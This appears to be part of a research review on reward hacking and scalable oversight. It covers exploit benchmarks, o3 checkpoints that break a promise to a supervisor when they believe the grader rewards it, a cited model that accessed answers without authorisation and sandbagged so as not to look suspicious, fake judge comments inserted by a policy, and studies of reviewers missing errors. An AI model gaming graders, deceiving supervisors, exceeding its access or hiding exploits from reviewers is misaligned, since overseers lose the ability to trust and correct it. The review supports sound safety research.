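In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models of many sizes on labels from a larger gold model, then optimised policies against them. With larger reward models, the policy reached a higher gold score before the score fell. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but did not overoptimise more. Since the gold model was right by definition, the experiment could not show whether larger policies are better at fooling raters.

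Larger reward models don't remove the problem either, as Abahana (2026) notes in *When RLHF Fails* when summarising that work. *HARVE* (2026) reports tests of eight public reward models with between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each had to choose between a good answer and one altered to exploit it, and they chose the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of exploit, but their training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. In Wolf and colleagues' repeated rounds, where the reward models were trained the same way, the larger one did better.

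Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave agents flawed reward functions in simulated environments and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing network size and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. Sometimes, past a certain level of capability, an agent switched to a different strategy and the true reward dropped sharply. In a traffic simulation, for instance, a controller learned to hold a car back from merging because this kept the average speed on the highway high.

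No rater judged these agents, so the experiments don't directly test whether human feedback exposes exploits. But if feedback is collected in batches, a batch from just before an abrupt switch would contain no examples of the new strategy, however careful the raters were.

### Exploit rates in newer models

Several recent benchmarks compare models by how often they exploit a test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

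Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between the two pass rates as reward hacking. But a model that tries to build a database without cheating and gets the interactions between features wrong will show the same difference, so part of the trend may only mean that better models write better software. Some agents clearly cheated, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

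*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts exploits directly, in tasks where models use tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 86% and 89% of the tasks and never used an exploit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6% on the same benchmark. The difference suggests that the kind of training matters at least as much as capability. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons.

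Some models may exploit tests less only because they find the tests easy. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that, for most models and games, exploits became more common as the games got harder. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that more capable Anthropic reasoning models exploited programming tests less, but notes that the exploits may have moved to harder tasks. The formula predicts this when $a$ falls.

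The trend is also not uniform. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates new AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple agent software.

All these benchmarks measure how often models exploit automatic tests. None measures how often a person would have approved the result.

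### Models that respond to what the grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied reward-seeking, the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Reward-seeking could help a model exploit any rater.

Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary use because the grader usually rewards what the user wants. To separate reward-seeking from serving the user, the researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on roughly 9,000 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, not how any AI model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

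The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used a particular style. Let $p_1$ be the rate in the copy whose documents say that the grader prefers this style, and $p_2$ the rate in the copy whose documents say that the other party prefers it. Their measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

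They applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and weaker and less certain on the other two.

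Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed about the grader multiplied its odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the late checkpoint had absorbed the documents better or was more likely to recall them because it reasoned for longer, but found that neither explained the results.

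When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one. A reward-seeking policy may therefore respond quickly once raters start rejecting an exploit. But it may give up the exploit only where it expects raters to notice. Judging by the new labels, the exploit would then seem to be gone, even though it continued in work that nobody checks.

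The paper cites a case of concealment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A rater who saw only the submission would have had no reason to object.

The measurements come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks and with automated graders. They show that this kind of training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but they don't show that released models respond to human raters the same way.

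### How well people check capable models

There is less evidence on people's own errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. Wen and colleagues found that people made more mistakes after a model had been trained on approval, though that model could not read most of the text it was answering questions about. The following studies each tested people on a single system, so they show which errors people miss but not whether people miss more as models improve.

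In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a silent defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily spotted the failures that the checks exposed, but they often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. If better models make fewer errors that crash a program, a growing share of the remaining errors will be silent.

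In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use a web-browsing agent. The employees could edit its plan and intervene, yet the final result was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In a later study with 12 participants, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

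Even experts can miss many errors in a model's outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

People may also become worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues this from earlier research on human inspectors, without new data. It adds that better accuracy may not reduce total harm. For example, if AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

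### Giving raters a critic

Developers can raise $k$ by giving raters a critique model, which points out possible faults in an answer so that the rater can check a specific claim instead of searching the whole answer. Models are already good at this in some fields. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that almost all the models it tested were better than a single human expert at identifying flawed medical answers, although a panel of clinicians might have beaten them.

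Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the baseline, called "consultancy", the judge heard only from the model that proposed the answer.

The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

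The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and relied on the criticism instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition is worrying because human raters may also be tempted to let the critic do the checking.

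Assistance also tends to miss errors that nobody expected. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both human readers and models found missing premises harder to spot than contradictions or fabrications. Model checkers found 31% of these omissions when given a general instruction and 79% when the instruction listed the kinds of error to look for, with the same false-alarm rate.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in written scoring criteria for medical answers. The criteria worked best when they named the facts to check, and scores often stayed the same when the researchers inserted an error the criteria did not cover. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no visible difference to the score. Someone who already knows about an exploit can write a criterion for it, but this counts as a developer correction.

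### Debate as a training method

Debate trains the critic as well as the policy. Two models, or two copies of one, argue about an answer, and each earns reward by convincing the judge. Proponents hope that a policy's growing skill will also make its critic better at exposing its tricks, so the judge does not have to detect them alone.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces human raters. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not updated during training. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

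In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The policy's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The solver earned $r$ and the critic $1-r$, so any gain for one was an equal loss for the other.

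The baseline clearly shows amplification. The judge assessed every new solution, so its feedback was always on-policy, yet the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. A person would probably have noticed the fake comments, so the speed of the decline doesn't apply to human raters.

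With debate, the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of falling. The peak itself was only a little higher:

| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. Some of its stability may come from slower training, since the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training would delay exploitation even if the critic did nothing, but it is a less natural explanation for the higher peak.

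The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote very long critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training would usually end with players exploiting the judge. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the weaker judge more reliable.

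In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. Progress was slow, even though the critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge's willingness to accept a correct argument may therefore limit what a better critic can achieve. When the researchers showed the judge two solutions side by side, the usual format for human feedback, the policy exploited the judge faster than in the baseline.

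#### Debate with human judges

People may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then chose again after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject.

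After a debate, people's accuracy in choosing true statements over false ones rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. If people's choices became training labels, the gain from debate would matter more than its modest size suggests, because most labels would then favour true statements instead of false ones.

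The evidence for that is not yet strong. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the other group about 80, so the difference of about nine points in final accuracy could easily be chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so random changes of answer would have moved it closer to 50%, though not past it. Combining several people's choices, weighted by their confidence, gave a higher final accuracy of 65.3%.

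When models judged the same debates, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Success with one kind of judge therefore does not reliably predict success with another, and Kenton and colleagues' training results still need to be tested with human judges. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters, so the debaters had no chance to learn what persuades people.

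### Longer tasks and later judgments

The case for amplification is strongest for long tasks, because raters see a smaller part of the work and judge fewer outputs, while the policy has more places to take a shortcut. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours for labelling. It can make 12,000 five-minute comparisons or 250 four-hour ones. If each comparison involves two outputs and 1% of outputs contain an exploit, raters would see about 240 outputs with exploits in the short tasks but only about five in the long ones.

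People also don't spend proportionally more time reviewing longer work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who gave agents mostly small tasks, then glanced at the agent while it worked or reviewed only the final output. They relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time, to notice problems along the way.

In SpecBench, the largest gaps between pass rates on visible and hidden tests grew with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on programs of under 10,000 lines but reached 100 on programs of over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. More attempts to improve the program did not reliably help, and in several settings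 they made the worst cases worse.

Cursor, whose coding agent learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool calls and asking unnecessary questions, is more hopeful about long tasks. It now gets feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be "less frequent but also crisper", because the user would judge a complete outcome instead of one edit.

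This is plausible for faults that show up in the outcome. A user may not notice one bad edit but will notice that the finished program doesn't start. It is less plausible for silent defects, which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed even in short tasks. Feedback on the whole outcome also doesn't identify which step was responsible. And a company that releases a new version every five hours would often get feedback on a six-hour task after replacing the version that did the work, so the feedback would no longer be fully on-policy.

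Some work will also go beyond what raters understand. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this applies to safety research done by AI systems. Training on human feedback makes their research look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch. AI systems can also produce far more research than people can review carefully. The paper does not measure this effect, and its argument assumes that training will select for convincing errors faster than reviewers or their tools learn to find them.

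### Whether the trends can be extended

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues propose that exploitation worsens as models become more capable. They suggest that models first exploit surface features such as length, then manipulate the evaluator, and later manipulate the tests and tools around it. Comparisons between models do not yet show that exploitation generally increases or decreases with capability.

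In SpecBench, the difference between the pass rates grows with program size and is smaller for better models. The growth cannot continue for long, because the difference can't exceed 100 points and has already reached that in some runs. Program size also explains only about a fifth of the variation. People will give better models longer tasks, so both trends will operate at once, and the benchmark does not show which will have the larger effect.

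The o3 results cover four points in time from one run. At the late checkpoint, the model's two rates of breaking its promise were already 87% and 9%, so the contrast has little room to grow on that task. The experiment did not test whether the tendency survives safety training.

Estimates for AI overseers are more systematic but come from games. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a contest between players with Elo ratings. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%. When the overseen system had a 400-point advantage over its overseer, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games. The chance fell further for stronger systems. These figures do not predict how human feedback will perform, because the overseers were AI systems and no policy learned from repeated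 judgments.

The outlook differs between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. If a program can verify a proof or run a thorough set of tests, $v$ and $k$ can stay high however capable the policy becomes, and a better policy earns more reward by being right. Exploits then depend on gaps in the check, which developers can look for with hidden tests. The check still has to cover what people want, and *EvilGenie* reports far more exploitation on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones.

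For advice, research plans or long reports, no such check exists, and a stronger model's honest work may be at least as hard to recognise as its exploits. A better answer can lose approval if the rater doesn't understand why it is better. Critics might help most with these tasks, but Kenton and colleagues warn that when there is no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones. The clearest measurements of critics and debate come from mathematics, programming, puzzles and factual claims, where researchers could compare the judge's verdict with the truth.
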